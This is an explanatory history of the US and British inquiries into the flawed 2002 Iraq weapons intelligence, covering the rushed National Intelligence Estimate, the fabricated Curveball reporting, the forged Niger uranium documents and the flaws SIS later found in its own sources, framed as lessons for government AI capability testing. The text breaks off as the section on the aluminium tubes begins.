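# The Inquiries into the Iraq Weapons Estimates and Their Lessons for State AI Testing

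## What was claimed about Iraq's weapons, and who investigated the error?

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq. American and British intelligence agencies had told their governments that Saddam Hussein's regime held chemical and biological weapons in defiance of the United Nations. Most of the American agencies also believed that he was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme. A US-led team then searched Iraq for sixteen months and found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and no active programme to make them.

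Three official inquiries investigated how the agencies had gone wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee and a British committee under Lord Butler both reported in July 2004, and a presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman followed in March 2005. Their reports are an unusually detailed public record of how professional assessors reached confident but mistaken conclusions about something they could not observe directly. Government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities also have to judge a partly hidden capability from incomplete evidence, and they can err by raising a false alarm or giving false reassurance.

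### The claims and the search

The main American statement was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies on a single question. The agencies approved this estimate, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), on 1 October 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war. It opens with its main conclusions, called key judgements, and gives a confidence level for some of them. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and forbidden missiles. They had moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, and low confidence about when Saddam would use whatever weapons he had.

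Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a coherent nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy accepted that there was a programme but doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were part of it. Those tubes were a large part of the evidence for the programme. The Air Force's intelligence director thought Iraq's new drone was mainly for reconnaissance.

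The post-war evidence comes mainly from the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction, and the DCI was the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the American intelligence agencies. The DCI and the Secretary of Defense commissioned the Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Duelfer, its last leader. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Robb-Silberman report, compares the pre-war claims with what the searchers found.

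| | Judgement of the U.S. Intelligence Community, October 2002 | Finding of the Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its programme and, if left unchecked, will probably have a weapon this decade | Iraq did not try to rebuild the programme after 1991, and its ability to do so decayed |
| Biological | Iraq has biological weapons and mobile plants for making the agents; most parts of the programme are larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile plants |
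| Chemical | Iraq has resumed production of mustard and nerve agents; it probably holds at least 100 metric tons, possibly 500 | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production; a small number of old, abandoned munitions |
| Drones | Iraq is developing a drone, probably to deliver biological agents | Iraq was working on small drones; no evidence of new chemical, biological or nuclear payloads for any delivery system |
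| Missiles | Iraq is deploying missiles that exceed the UN's 150 km range limit; it may also be hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | Iraq did field missiles that broke the limit; no evidence that it kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991 |

The gap was especially wide on biological weapons. Salon (2004) quoted the Group's finding of no direct evidence that Iraq had plans for a new programme after 1996. The Estimate had included the mobile plants almost entirely on the word of one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented them.

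The missile judgement was largely right. In February 2003, before the invasion, the UN convened a panel of experts and, based on its work, ordered Iraq to destroy one of the missiles, the Al Samud II. The Iraq Survey Group later found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had reached production. Missiles were also the only field in which the UN let Iraq work openly, up to the range limit, so outsiders had hardware to examine. However, the agencies were wrong to infer from gaps in Iraq's accounts to UN inspectors that it had a hidden Scud force.

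Saddam meant to rebuild some of the weapons once sanctions ended, according to the Group's findings as quoted in *The search for WMD*, part of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry. But his regime had no written plan for doing so and no staff or infrastructure in place, according to the summary of the same report in the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found*.

The Butler Review, formally the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), gives the clearest definitions of terms that people confused in 2002. A country has a *programme* when it is putting people and resources, under some management, into developing or producing a weapon. It has a *capability* when it has the knowledge, facilities and raw materials to produce the weapon if required. Neither means that a weapon exists, and a leader's wish to have one is not enough for either. The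 Estimate claimed that Iraq had weapons and active programmes. Except in the case of missiles, searchers found mostly a wish to have weapons, along with some of the people and equipment that might one day have been used to produce them.

British assessors made a similar but smaller mistake about the nuclear programme. In March 2002 they judged that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons but could not make one from its own resources while sanctions lasted. According to a post-war comparison quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, they were wrong that a programme existed but right about Iraq's ambitions and the effect of sanctions.

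In his covering message to the Iraq Survey Group report, Duelfer wrote that where his team "found no evidence", it might be more accurate to say that they had recognised none. Saddam often gave guidance by hint, so the lack of a written order proved little, and his ministers often did not know the truth themselves. This limits what anyone can conclude about Saddam's intentions. It matters much less for the stockpiles, since hundreds of tons of chemical agent are harder to miss than an unspoken instruction. In addenda of 2005, which the Iraq Inquiry summarises, the Group expected small numbers of degraded chemical weapons from before 1991 to keep turning up, and judged that they posed no militarily significant threat.

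### How the agencies make a judgement

Intelligence, in the narrow sense, is information that a government acquires against the wishes of the people who hold it. Collectors get it mainly from human sources, intercepted communications and imagery such as satellite photographs. They also receive reports from liaison services, which are foreign services that share their intelligence.

Raw reports then go through several stages, which the Committee of Privy Counsellors described. Human reporting has the greatest need for the first, validation, because it often arrives second-hand or worse. The agency that collected it has to check whether the source could know what he claims to know, whether each person in the chain has quoted him properly, and whether he is making things up for money or to please. Next comes analysis, in which specialists fit scattered reports together. The specialists need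 the right expertise. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert declared that the object on German test stands could not be a rocket, because he knew only solid-fuel rockets and the V-2 used liquid fuel. The last stage is assessment, in which officials put the analysed material in context and set out what it means for policy.

Weapons programmes are hard for intelligence agencies to assess at every stage. Much of the equipment is dual use, meaning it also has civilian or conventional military purposes. The state being watched also hides what it is doing and misleads observers. Agencies also face questions they can only answer with a judgement, such as how a leader would react in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Butler's committee called these mysteries and distinguished them from secrets, such as the enemy's order of battle, which an agency can hope to discover.

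In Washington, an official in the executive branch, a member of Congress or a military commander can request Estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) contains an account of the usual steps:

1. Officials write terms of reference, an outline of the questions to answer.
2. A National Intelligence Officer, a senior official responsible for a subject area across all the agencies, manages the drafting. The drafter may come from an agency, from the officer's own staff or from outside government.
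3. Experts in each agency comment on the draft and then meet to argue out their differences. An agency that cannot persuade the others may write a dissent.
4. A panel of outside experts reads the draft, and the Estimate includes a summary of their views.
5. The heads of the agencies, with the Director of Central Intelligence in the chair, approve the text, typically on the day they receive it.

This process typically takes three to six months, though 1994 guidelines allowed a fast track of two to three weeks. During the 1956 Suez crisis, the agencies drafted and cleared an Estimate within hours.

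The British system is smaller. An Assessments Staff of about thirty officials, on loan to the Cabinet Office from other departments, drafts each paper. Groups of specialists usually debate the draft before it goes to the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where the heads of the intelligence agencies sit with senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Treasury. The people who collect intelligence and the people who use it therefore agree on a single text. If the evidence is unclear, the JIC may offer more than one interpretation, but every member has to accept each of them as viable. Unlike an Estimate, a JIC paper records no dissents, so a minister reading it cannot see which agency disagreed or why.

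### An Estimate in nineteen days

The American agencies had never written an Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes. Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September 2002, and Senator Bob Graham, then chairman of the intelligence committee, made the same request the next day. By the morning of 12 September, the Director, George Tenet, had ordered work to begin.

Four National Intelligence Officers divided the work. Because they had so little time, they began by copying language from papers the agencies had already written. They sent out a draft on 23 September and held one all-day coordination meeting on 25 September. A second draft followed on 26 September. The agency heads approved the Estimate on 1 October and had it printed the same day.

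Outside review was the step omitted. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, to which the four officers belonged, told Senate staff that their joint work had amounted to a "virtual peer review". He thought outsiders would have been "an amen chorus", since nobody held a different view, but nobody tested that prediction. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Estimate itself, which included dissents from inside the government on the nuclear programme and on the drone.

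The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records that several participants thought the haste in preparing the estimate had done some damage. A CIA biological weapons analyst regretted the flat statement that Baghdad *has* chemical and biological weapons, and would have preferred "we assess that Baghdad has" them. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgement on the drone, but said he never joined the Air Force's dissent because the process moved so fast. An Energy Department analyst believed that, with more time, the agencies might have laid out evidence that contradicted some of the claims.

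Yet most of the analysts also told the committee that their basic conclusions would have been the same with more time. The senators agreed, concluding that more time might have removed minor inaccuracies but none of the fundamental flaws. Much of the text came from papers that the agencies had written and agreed without such a deadline, which supports that view. Haste can explain why a phrase such as "we assess" was left out, but it cannot explain the underlying belief, because the agencies held it before they wrote the Estimate.

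### Three inquiries with different powers

The Senate committee, which already oversaw the intelligence agencies, opened its own review in June 2003. The other two inquiries were set up by the leaders who had taken their countries to war. Prime Minister Tony Blair's government announced the Butler committee on 3 February 2004, and three days later President George W. Bush signed the order creating what became the WMD Commission (2005).

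| | Senate Intelligence Committee | Committee of Privy Counsellors (Butler) | WMD Commission (Robb-Silberman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The committee acted on its own authority | The Prime Minister | The President |
| Members | 17 senators, with Pat Roberts (Republican) as chairman and John Rockefeller (Democrat) as vice chairman | Lord Butler, Sir John Chilcot, Lord Inge, Michael Mates MP and Ann Taylor MP | Co-chairs: Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, an appeals court judge |
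| Dates | June 2003 to July 2004 | February to July 2004 | February 2004 to March 2005 |
| Terms of reference | Quality of US intelligence on Iraq's weapons, terrorist ties, regional threat and human rights record; whether the judgements were reasonable; whether anyone had influenced them | Intelligence on weapons programmes in all countries of concern; accuracy of the intelligence on Iraq; discrepancies between what the government gathered, evaluated and used, and what searchers later found | Whether US agencies had the authority, organisation and resources to warn of weapons proliferation, with Iraq as one case study |
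| Witnesses and documents | Interviews with more than 200 people; about 15,000 pages at the outset and over 30,000 more on request | 47 witnesses; JIC assessments, the intelligence beneath them and government policy papers | Hundreds of interviews; every document the agencies had used for their judgements on Iraq |
| What it could not examine, or left out | The President's daily briefs; officials' use of the intelligence, left to a second phase; the accuracy of the weapons judgements | The actions of US agencies; the Survey Group's final report, not yet published | Policymakers' use of the intelligence |

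The President's Daily Brief is a set of short intelligence articles that the President receives each morning. The White House refused to let the Senate Intelligence Committee see even the articles on Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. Without them, the committee wrote, it could not fully determine whether the agencies had properly passed on their judgements to policymakers. The committee also left for a second phase the question of whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. Its reports from that phase included *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). Crail reported in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the last parts did not appear until June 2008.

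Robb and Silberman's commissioners did read the relevant daily briefs, but they had no authority to investigate what policymakers had done with the intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* described this omission as particularly controversial. So neither American inquiry, in its first report, could trace a claim from its source to the President and then to a public speech. Butler's committee came closer because it had both the intelligence and the policy papers, though it relied on department heads to certify that they had handed over everything relevant. It could do this only for Britain, and it deliberately made no comment on the American agencies, which worked closely with the British ones.

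The Senate Intelligence Committee finished before the Survey Group did, so it asked only whether the evidence available in 2002 supported the judgements, not whether they were true. The senators observed that a careful analyst can be completely wrong and a careless one completely right. Their staff tried to set aside post-war discoveries until they had worked through the pre-war reporting, so as to see it as the analysts had. Robb and Silberman had the Survey Group's findings and could ask both questions, but this left them less protected against hindsight, which they called an occupational hazard for such commissions.

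The Senate committee concluded that most of the Estimate's major key judgements either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it, though it found the judgement on ballistic missiles reasonable. The committee blamed a series of failures, particularly in analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to weigh and present evidence.

The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion or culpable negligence in the JIC's assessments. But it found that the British government's public dossier of September 2002 went to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making clear enough how weak that intelligence was.

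Robb and Silberman told the President that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. They called this a major intelligence failure and faulted the agencies for how they had made and communicated their assessments, as well as for reaching the wrong answers.

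## How did unchecked sources gain so much influence?

Curveball, an informant and refugee, made up the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. American intelligence officers did not question him about them until March 2004, a year after the invasion. The Estimate also drew on a man whom American officials had already declared a fabricator, and its claim about uranium from Niger came from reports based on forged documents. In Britain, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which runs the country's human sources abroad, rechecked its sources after the war and found problems with the reporting from three of its six most important sources.

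### A source nobody vetted

Curveball was a chemical engineer who had left Iraq and wanted asylum. *CURVEBALL Background*, a memo by Vice Admiral Jacoby (2005), then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), describes the claim that made Curveball valuable, which was that he had managed a project to build mobile biological weapons plants and had helped design them. He told this to Germany's intelligence service, which passed it to the DIA, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The DIA's human-intelligence unit, the Defense HUMINT Service, then sent it to the other agencies. According to the WMD Commission, the unit distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

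Curveball described seven plants, some on trucks and some on railway cars, and said production began in 1997. He also claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. He spoke in English and Arabic, his debriefers recorded his words in their own language, and Defense HUMINT officers translated that record into English before American analysts read it. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that these translations had caused some misunderstandings.

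The Germans refused to let the Americans meet him, saying he would not talk to Americans. That made validation harder, but the CIA routinely tries to check sources it cannot meet. Defense HUMINT did not try, and one of its officials told the commission that it was only a "conduit" for the reports and that a source was validated once analysts found his information credible.

The commission rejected this division of labour. An analyst can tell whether a story is consistent, whether the technology would work and whether the source's claimed job would have let him see what he describes. Only the people who collect intelligence can find out whether he really held that job, what he wants and whether a hostile service controls him. In Curveball's case the analysts found the story plausible, but nobody in the US government made these other checks.

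Defense HUMINT, the unit that handled Curveball, was not sure what he had claimed. When Senate staff asked for an assessment of him in December 2003, the unit replied that he had never said his project was used to make biological agents. It withdrew that statement a month later. The officer who wrote the reply had primary responsibility for collecting and reporting Curveball's information, and he explained that he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

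Meanwhile the official wording had become firmer. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested that Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had the mobile plants. This was partly the result of layering, the practice of building on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainty forward.

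### Warnings that analysts explained away

The only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the war was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. The specialist met him in May 2000 to check for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, as his story of the accident implied. The result was inconclusive. But the specialist noticed that Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The specialist later told Senate staff that the case officer had "fallen in love with his asset" and believed every word.

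Another warning came early in 2001, when the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators and that his accounts contained inconsistencies. That service was still inclined to believe a significant part of what he said because the technical detail was so good. Both services continued to back his reporting officially. The commission accepted that the early signs pointed more to instability than to lying.

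One piece of evidence did contradict the story itself. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noted that satellite images of a site he had described showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. American analysts set this aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible. They also speculated that the wall had been put up temporarily to fool satellites. This was possible, since Iraq had a record of hiding its activities and misleading observers. But an analyst who reasons this way can keep trusting any source, however badly his story fits the images.

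Some people who relied on Curveball never heard the warnings. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from analysts at other agencies who needed it. A State Department biological weapons analyst said he had not known of the specialist's concern about Curveball's drinking. He also told Senate staff that, without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive to build mobile plants and was trying to obtain parts that would support such a programme.

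### The doubts before Powell's speech

In the autumn of 2002 James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's human sources, wanted access to Curveball to strengthen the agency's confidence in him. The chief of the directorate's regional division took the request to a German representative over lunch in late September or early October. According to the division chief, the German said that a meeting would be a waste of time and that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The German added that his service would deny all this if pressed, to avoid embarrassment.

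The division chief says he passed this on to his superiors, his staff and the CIA's weapons analysts. He did not think it mattered much, because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence about biological weapons.

On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, held a meeting to settle how far the CIA should trust Curveball. One of the division's officers argued that nobody had vetted him. She pointed out that his stories had improved over time and that he had become less forthcoming once he had the right to stay in Germany. A CIA weapons analyst replied that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The exchange was heated, and the analyst seems to have won. McLaughlin's assistant regarded the analyst as the master of the case. His draft summary gave five reasons for believing Curveball before mentioning that a foreign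 service might be lowering its opinion of him.

The next day the Germans again refused access, but agreed that the Americans could use the information in public if they protected the source.

Early in 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing to present the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove anything doubtful from the speech. The accounts of what happened next conflict:

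- The division chief says that he struck the Curveball material from a draft and warned McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator. McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and said he would never have let the material through after such a warning. Pavitt and the division's officer both remembered the division chief telling them about the conversation.
- McLaughlin did recall asking the weapons analyst about Curveball in January or February. She gave him strong assurances.
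- The division chief says that he told Tenet by telephone, on the night before the speech, that the German reporting had problems. Tenet agreed that they had spoken that evening but denied that they had discussed Curveball.

The written record is less open to dispute. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it on such an important topic. On 3 February McLaughlin's assistant asked for an update on where Curveball was and what might happen if he or the press began to talk, which was mainly a question about publicity. On 4 February the specialist who had met Curveball emailed his concerns to a senior officer on the CIA's Iraq weapons task force. Powell described the mobile plants to the Security Council the next day.

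The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell. It observed that criticism of Curveball grew milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. The interviews suggest that the doubts also lost force because several of the operations officers who heard them did not know how much of the biological weapons case depended on this one man. Pavitt told the commission that he had not known either. McLaughlin's assistant did know, but he deferred to the analyst who believed Curveball. Had the Estimate stated plainly that the case rested mostly on one unvetted source, the division chief would hardly have thought the German's warning unimportant.

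### How the story collapsed

In April and May 2003, American and allied forces found two trailers in Iraq. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out components like those he had described, but the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. CIA analysts went to Iraq that summer and interviewed the people he had named as colleagues. They all denied knowing of any such project, and the supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors said his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. His relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the fatal accident in 1998, and travel records confirmed this.

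The analysts who did this work told the head of the Survey Group in October 2003 that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Some of their colleagues and the CIA's managers kept defending it for months. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA question Curveball, who was a source for their intelligence service, the BND. The interviewers asked about the six-foot wall that would have blocked the trailers, and he could not or would not explain it. *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, the CIA's memo on the interviews, concluded that he had fabricated his claimed access to the project. The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports.

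The CIA guessed that Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, had lied to obtain permanent asylum. In February 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had invented the story, but said he had wanted to bring down Saddam's regime.

Better vetting alone would probably not have corrected the Estimate. In the commission's view, the judgement on biological weapons failed mainly because analysts already assumed that Iraq had a programme, and so accepted one man's word as grounds for "high confidence". Even an honest source would have been weak evidence for so broad a conclusion if the agencies had no access to him.

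### A known fabricator and the arithmetic of corroboration

The Estimate attributed its judgement on mobile plants to multiple sources. There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject and the other three had supplied one each. One of those three, another asylum seeker, took back his statement after the war, but Defense HUMINT never corrected or recalled his report.

Another was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam, brought to the DIA in February 2002. His DIA debriefer thought that much of his information was embellished and that someone had coached him. The March report mentioned neither suspicion, described him as a new source "who is considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph test. By May the DIA had issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning that some of his information was invented. In July a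 senior intelligence officer repeated the concerns to the State Department, but that same month analysts began using his report again. It went into the Estimate, which named him, and then into Powell's speech.

This happened because Defense HUMINT issued the warning without recalling the original report or attaching the warning to it. An analyst who found the report in the files had to remember that a warning existed and recognise whose report it was, which was not always obvious from the text. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check Powell's speech but said nothing, because he did not realise that the passage on mobile laboratories came from the man the warning was about. The agencies also had no system for tracing which finished papers had used which source, so they could not easily correct everything that a bad report had influenced.

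His report supported Curveball less than it seemed to. Senate staff noted that it was about mobile laboratories for research and did not discuss production.

The analysts also counted satellite images as corroboration because the buildings Curveball had named stood where he said they did. The images showed no mobile plants. At the December meeting, the division's officer pointed out that the evidence confirmed Curveball had been to these places, but not that he knew of any weapons work there.

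The number of reports on a claim matters much less than whether they are independent, and some simple arithmetic shows by how much. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from the Iraq case. Suppose that a report of mobile plants is three times likelier if the plants exist than if they do not. An analyst who begins with even odds should multiply the odds by three for every independent report. Four such reports give

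1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81,

or odds of 81 to 1 that the plants exist, a probability of about 99 per cent.

Now suppose that all four reports retell what one man said. The first still multiplies the odds by three. But once he has told his story, the retellings will arrive whether it is true or false, so each of them multiplies the odds by one:

1 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3.

The odds that the claim is true are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the retellings for independent reports will feel almost certain that it is true, despite a one in four chance that it is false.

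A variant of the example shows what vetting can add. Suppose an honest source would report the plants if and only if they existed, while a fabricator would report them either way. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the man is a fabricator, he is certain to report the plants if they exist and has a 10 per cent chance of reporting them if they do not. His report would therefore raise the odds that the plants exist from even to 10 to 1. Repeating the story or adding detail would not raise the odds further, because a fabricator would do the same. A background check that cut the chance that he is a fabricator to 1 per cent would raise the odds to 100 to 1.

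The CIA's analysts knew that Curveball was one man, but their readers were less able to see this because the Estimate referred to multiple sources. The commission found a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, where repeated articles on the same topic gave an impression of mounting evidence even when every report came from one source.

### The forged uranium documents

Niger, in West Africa, exports uranium. The Estimate stated that Iraq was trying to obtain uranium ore and yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. It also stated that, according to a foreign service, Niger planned to send several tons. The Niger claim came mainly from three reports that a liaison service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One included the purported exact text of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for the sale of 500 tons.

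In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who knew Niger, to ask about the deal there. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if one existed. The former prime minister also described a meeting in June 1999 with an Iraqi delegation that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He had taken this to mean uranium, and had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. So Wilson's report was evidence against a sale but gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in one.

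An Italian journalist gave the documents themselves to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, just after the agencies had finished the Estimate. CIA officers received copies from the State Department but didn't keep them or send them to headquarters, because the State Department already had them. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau told the other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. CIA weapons analysts did not ask for copies until several months later.

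Meanwhile, analysts kept using the uranium claim. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, asked what evidence besides the aluminium tubes pointed to a nuclear programme. The analysts cited attempts to buy uranium in Africa and left out the doubts about the documents. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa. The CIA had reviewed the speech, and nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove the line.

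When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received copies from the United States, its staff saw at once that they were forgeries. The letterhead and signatures were wrong, and some officials had incorrect titles. The paper describing the agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA then examined the papers and agreed. It also concluded that the three original liaison reports had been based on them, and recalled those reports in April 2003.

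The commission attributed the main nuclear error chiefly to the misreading of the tubes, not to the forgeries. But the forgeries did affect one agency's vote. Although the Department of Energy's own specialists had rejected the tubes argument, the majority's best, the department sided with the majority partly because of the Niger reporting. No other agency relied on that reporting in the Estimate.

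The British government had also claimed, in its dossier of September 2002, that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The Committee of Privy Counsellors examined this after the forgery had become public and still called the underlying intelligence credible, for these reasons:

- All parties accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999.
- Several different sources had told the British that the purpose of the visit was to acquire uranium, which made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports.
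- The government had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any.
- The British did not have the forged documents when they made their assessment.

The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The CIA did not have the forged documents either when it received the three liaison reports, yet those reports turned out to be based on them. The British case therefore depends on whether its several sources were independent of one another and of the forger. The committee saw the intelligence from these sources but did not publish enough of it for outsiders to judge.

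Other evidence weakens the claim that Iraq sought uranium from Niger. The Iraqi official who made the 1999 visit told the atomic energy agency that he had gone only to deliver an invitation to Niger's president, and extracts from his travel report supported his account. The agency found no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, though it said it could not prove that Iraq had never tried. In June 2003 the CIA told Tenet that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The committee's finding is best read as a defence of what British officials could reasonably believe in 2002, not as proof that Iraq sought uranium in Niger.

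### What SIS found when it rechecked its sources

SIS had five main human sources of its own on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. It also received Curveball's reports through the Germans. After the war it tried to find out which of these sources had been reliable and gave the results to Butler's committee.

| Source | Contribution | Position in July 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| First dominant source | Many reports; accurate and authoritative on some issues | On weapons production and stocks, he had passed on what his contacts in Baghdad told him |
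| Second dominant source | Reports from a new sub-source on the production and possession of weapons | Serious doubt about the sub-source |
| New source "on trial" | Two reports in September 2002 on the production of agents | SIS had withdrawn both reports |
| Two further sources | A less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons | SIS still regarded both as reliable |
| Liaison source (Curveball) | Almost all the intelligence on mobile plants | Reports seriously flawed |

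The main sources supplied about three-quarters of the reports that SIS circulated on these subjects in 2002, and the two dominant sources alone supplied about two-thirds. The sources that held up when SIS later checked them were the less alarming ones. But SIS already knew by then that no stockpiles had turned up, which may have made the milder reports look better. An informant who had told the truth might also have had good reason to deny it after the regime fell.

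A source could be influential without reporting often. The first report from the man "on trial" arrived in mid-September 2002, too late for the JIC's main assessment but in time to reassure the officials drafting the dossier that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. SIS thought the source so sensitive that it did not show the report to the Defence Intelligence Staff's technical experts, who could have commented on its credibility. When SIS later interviewed the supposed original source, he denied having supplied the information.

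The committee thought that long reporting chains were one reason for so many failures. SIS generally had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes. Agents who reported reliably on their own work depended on sub-sources for the rest, and sometimes on the sub-sources' own contacts. SIS also asked proven agents about matters well outside their usual subjects, which made their reports more speculative. Because it had so few sources and needed intelligence urgently, it trusted untried ones more than usual. SIS's checks also cast doubt on a link in the reporting chain behind the dossier's claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes.

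British assessors at first treated Curveball with more caution than the Americans did. For two years the JIC described his reports as technically credible but uncorroborated. Then in September 2002 an established SIS source quoted a new sub-source who had heard of mobile fermentation equipment built for the Iraqi military, supposedly to make a protein supplement. The informant suspected another purpose but did not connect the equipment with biological weapons. The JIC took this as a degree of corroboration, and the dossier stated that recent intelligence confirmed that the mobile plants existed.

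Butler's committee concluded that over-reliance on exiles and dissidents, who had their own motives for exaggerating the threat, was not a major cause of the British failure. It noted that the JIC had been careful with Curveball until other human intelligence seemed to support him. SIS had also warned readers about the second dominant source's sub-source as soon as it learned of his links to opposition groups, and the later doubts about him were unrelated to those links.

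The committee's explanation of the problems with Curveball's reports has not held up well. It attributed them to misunderstandings between services, saying that he had described a wet slurry, which does not keep well enough to stockpile, and that this detail was lost before the reports reached London. SIS still considered it premature to discount everything he had said. The American investigators found that he had invented his part in the project, and as an asylum seeker he had a motive to do so. The committee's broader finding is sounder, because the failures of the dominant sources and the source "on trial" came from hearsay, long reporting chains and weak checking. The CIA likewise concluded after the war that sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress had a negligible effect on the overall assessments.

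Two witnesses attributed the weak checking to the way SIS was organised. SIS used to keep its "Requirements" officers, who judged the quality of reports, separate from the "Production" side, which ran sources and issued their reporting. In the mid-1990s, after budget cuts, it merged the two in some areas to save staff and free people for operations. A single team leader then became responsible for all the output. One witness said this made quality control secondary to the leader's need to produce results. Requirements posts also went to more junior officers, who were less able to challenge a case. The other witness agreed about the merger's effect and added that SIS had too few experienced people working on Iraq, so it graded some sources with dubious motives as more reliable than they were.

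The Chief of SIS defended the change, saying it was meant to make the people running operations answer for the accuracy of their reports as well as the number. He denied that it had weakened the Requirements function. He admitted that SIS had lacked experienced staff and had been under pressure to produce more on Iraq from mid-2002. SIS had introduced tougher rules for evaluating sources between 1999 and 2001, but they took so much work that the service had not applied them to every case.

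The committee largely agreed with the witnesses. It concluded that the reorganisation had weakened quality control, and that this and a shortage of staff had harmed the validation of some Iraqi sources. But SIS's reporting on other countries, and on the network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, persuaded the committee that the procedures worked when officers applied them properly, so it did not think the merger made good checking impossible.

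## How did ambiguous evidence become firm judgements?

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 aluminium tubes, and that summer authorities abroad seized a shipment of about 2,000. Analysts could measure and test the tubes, so the case built on them did not depend on an informant's honesty. Most of the agencies still reached the wrong answer. The WMD Commission stressed that this problem differed from most in intelligence, because the critical facts were technical and analysts either knew them or could have found them out.

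A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor. This raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs. One centrifuge enriches very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them in a cascade. The rotor must be strong and light, and so must the tube that holds a small artillery rocket's motor. The alloy Iraq wanted, 7075-T6 aluminium, suits both. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any use, so the illegality of the purchase did not show what the tubes were for.

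### The case for centrifuges

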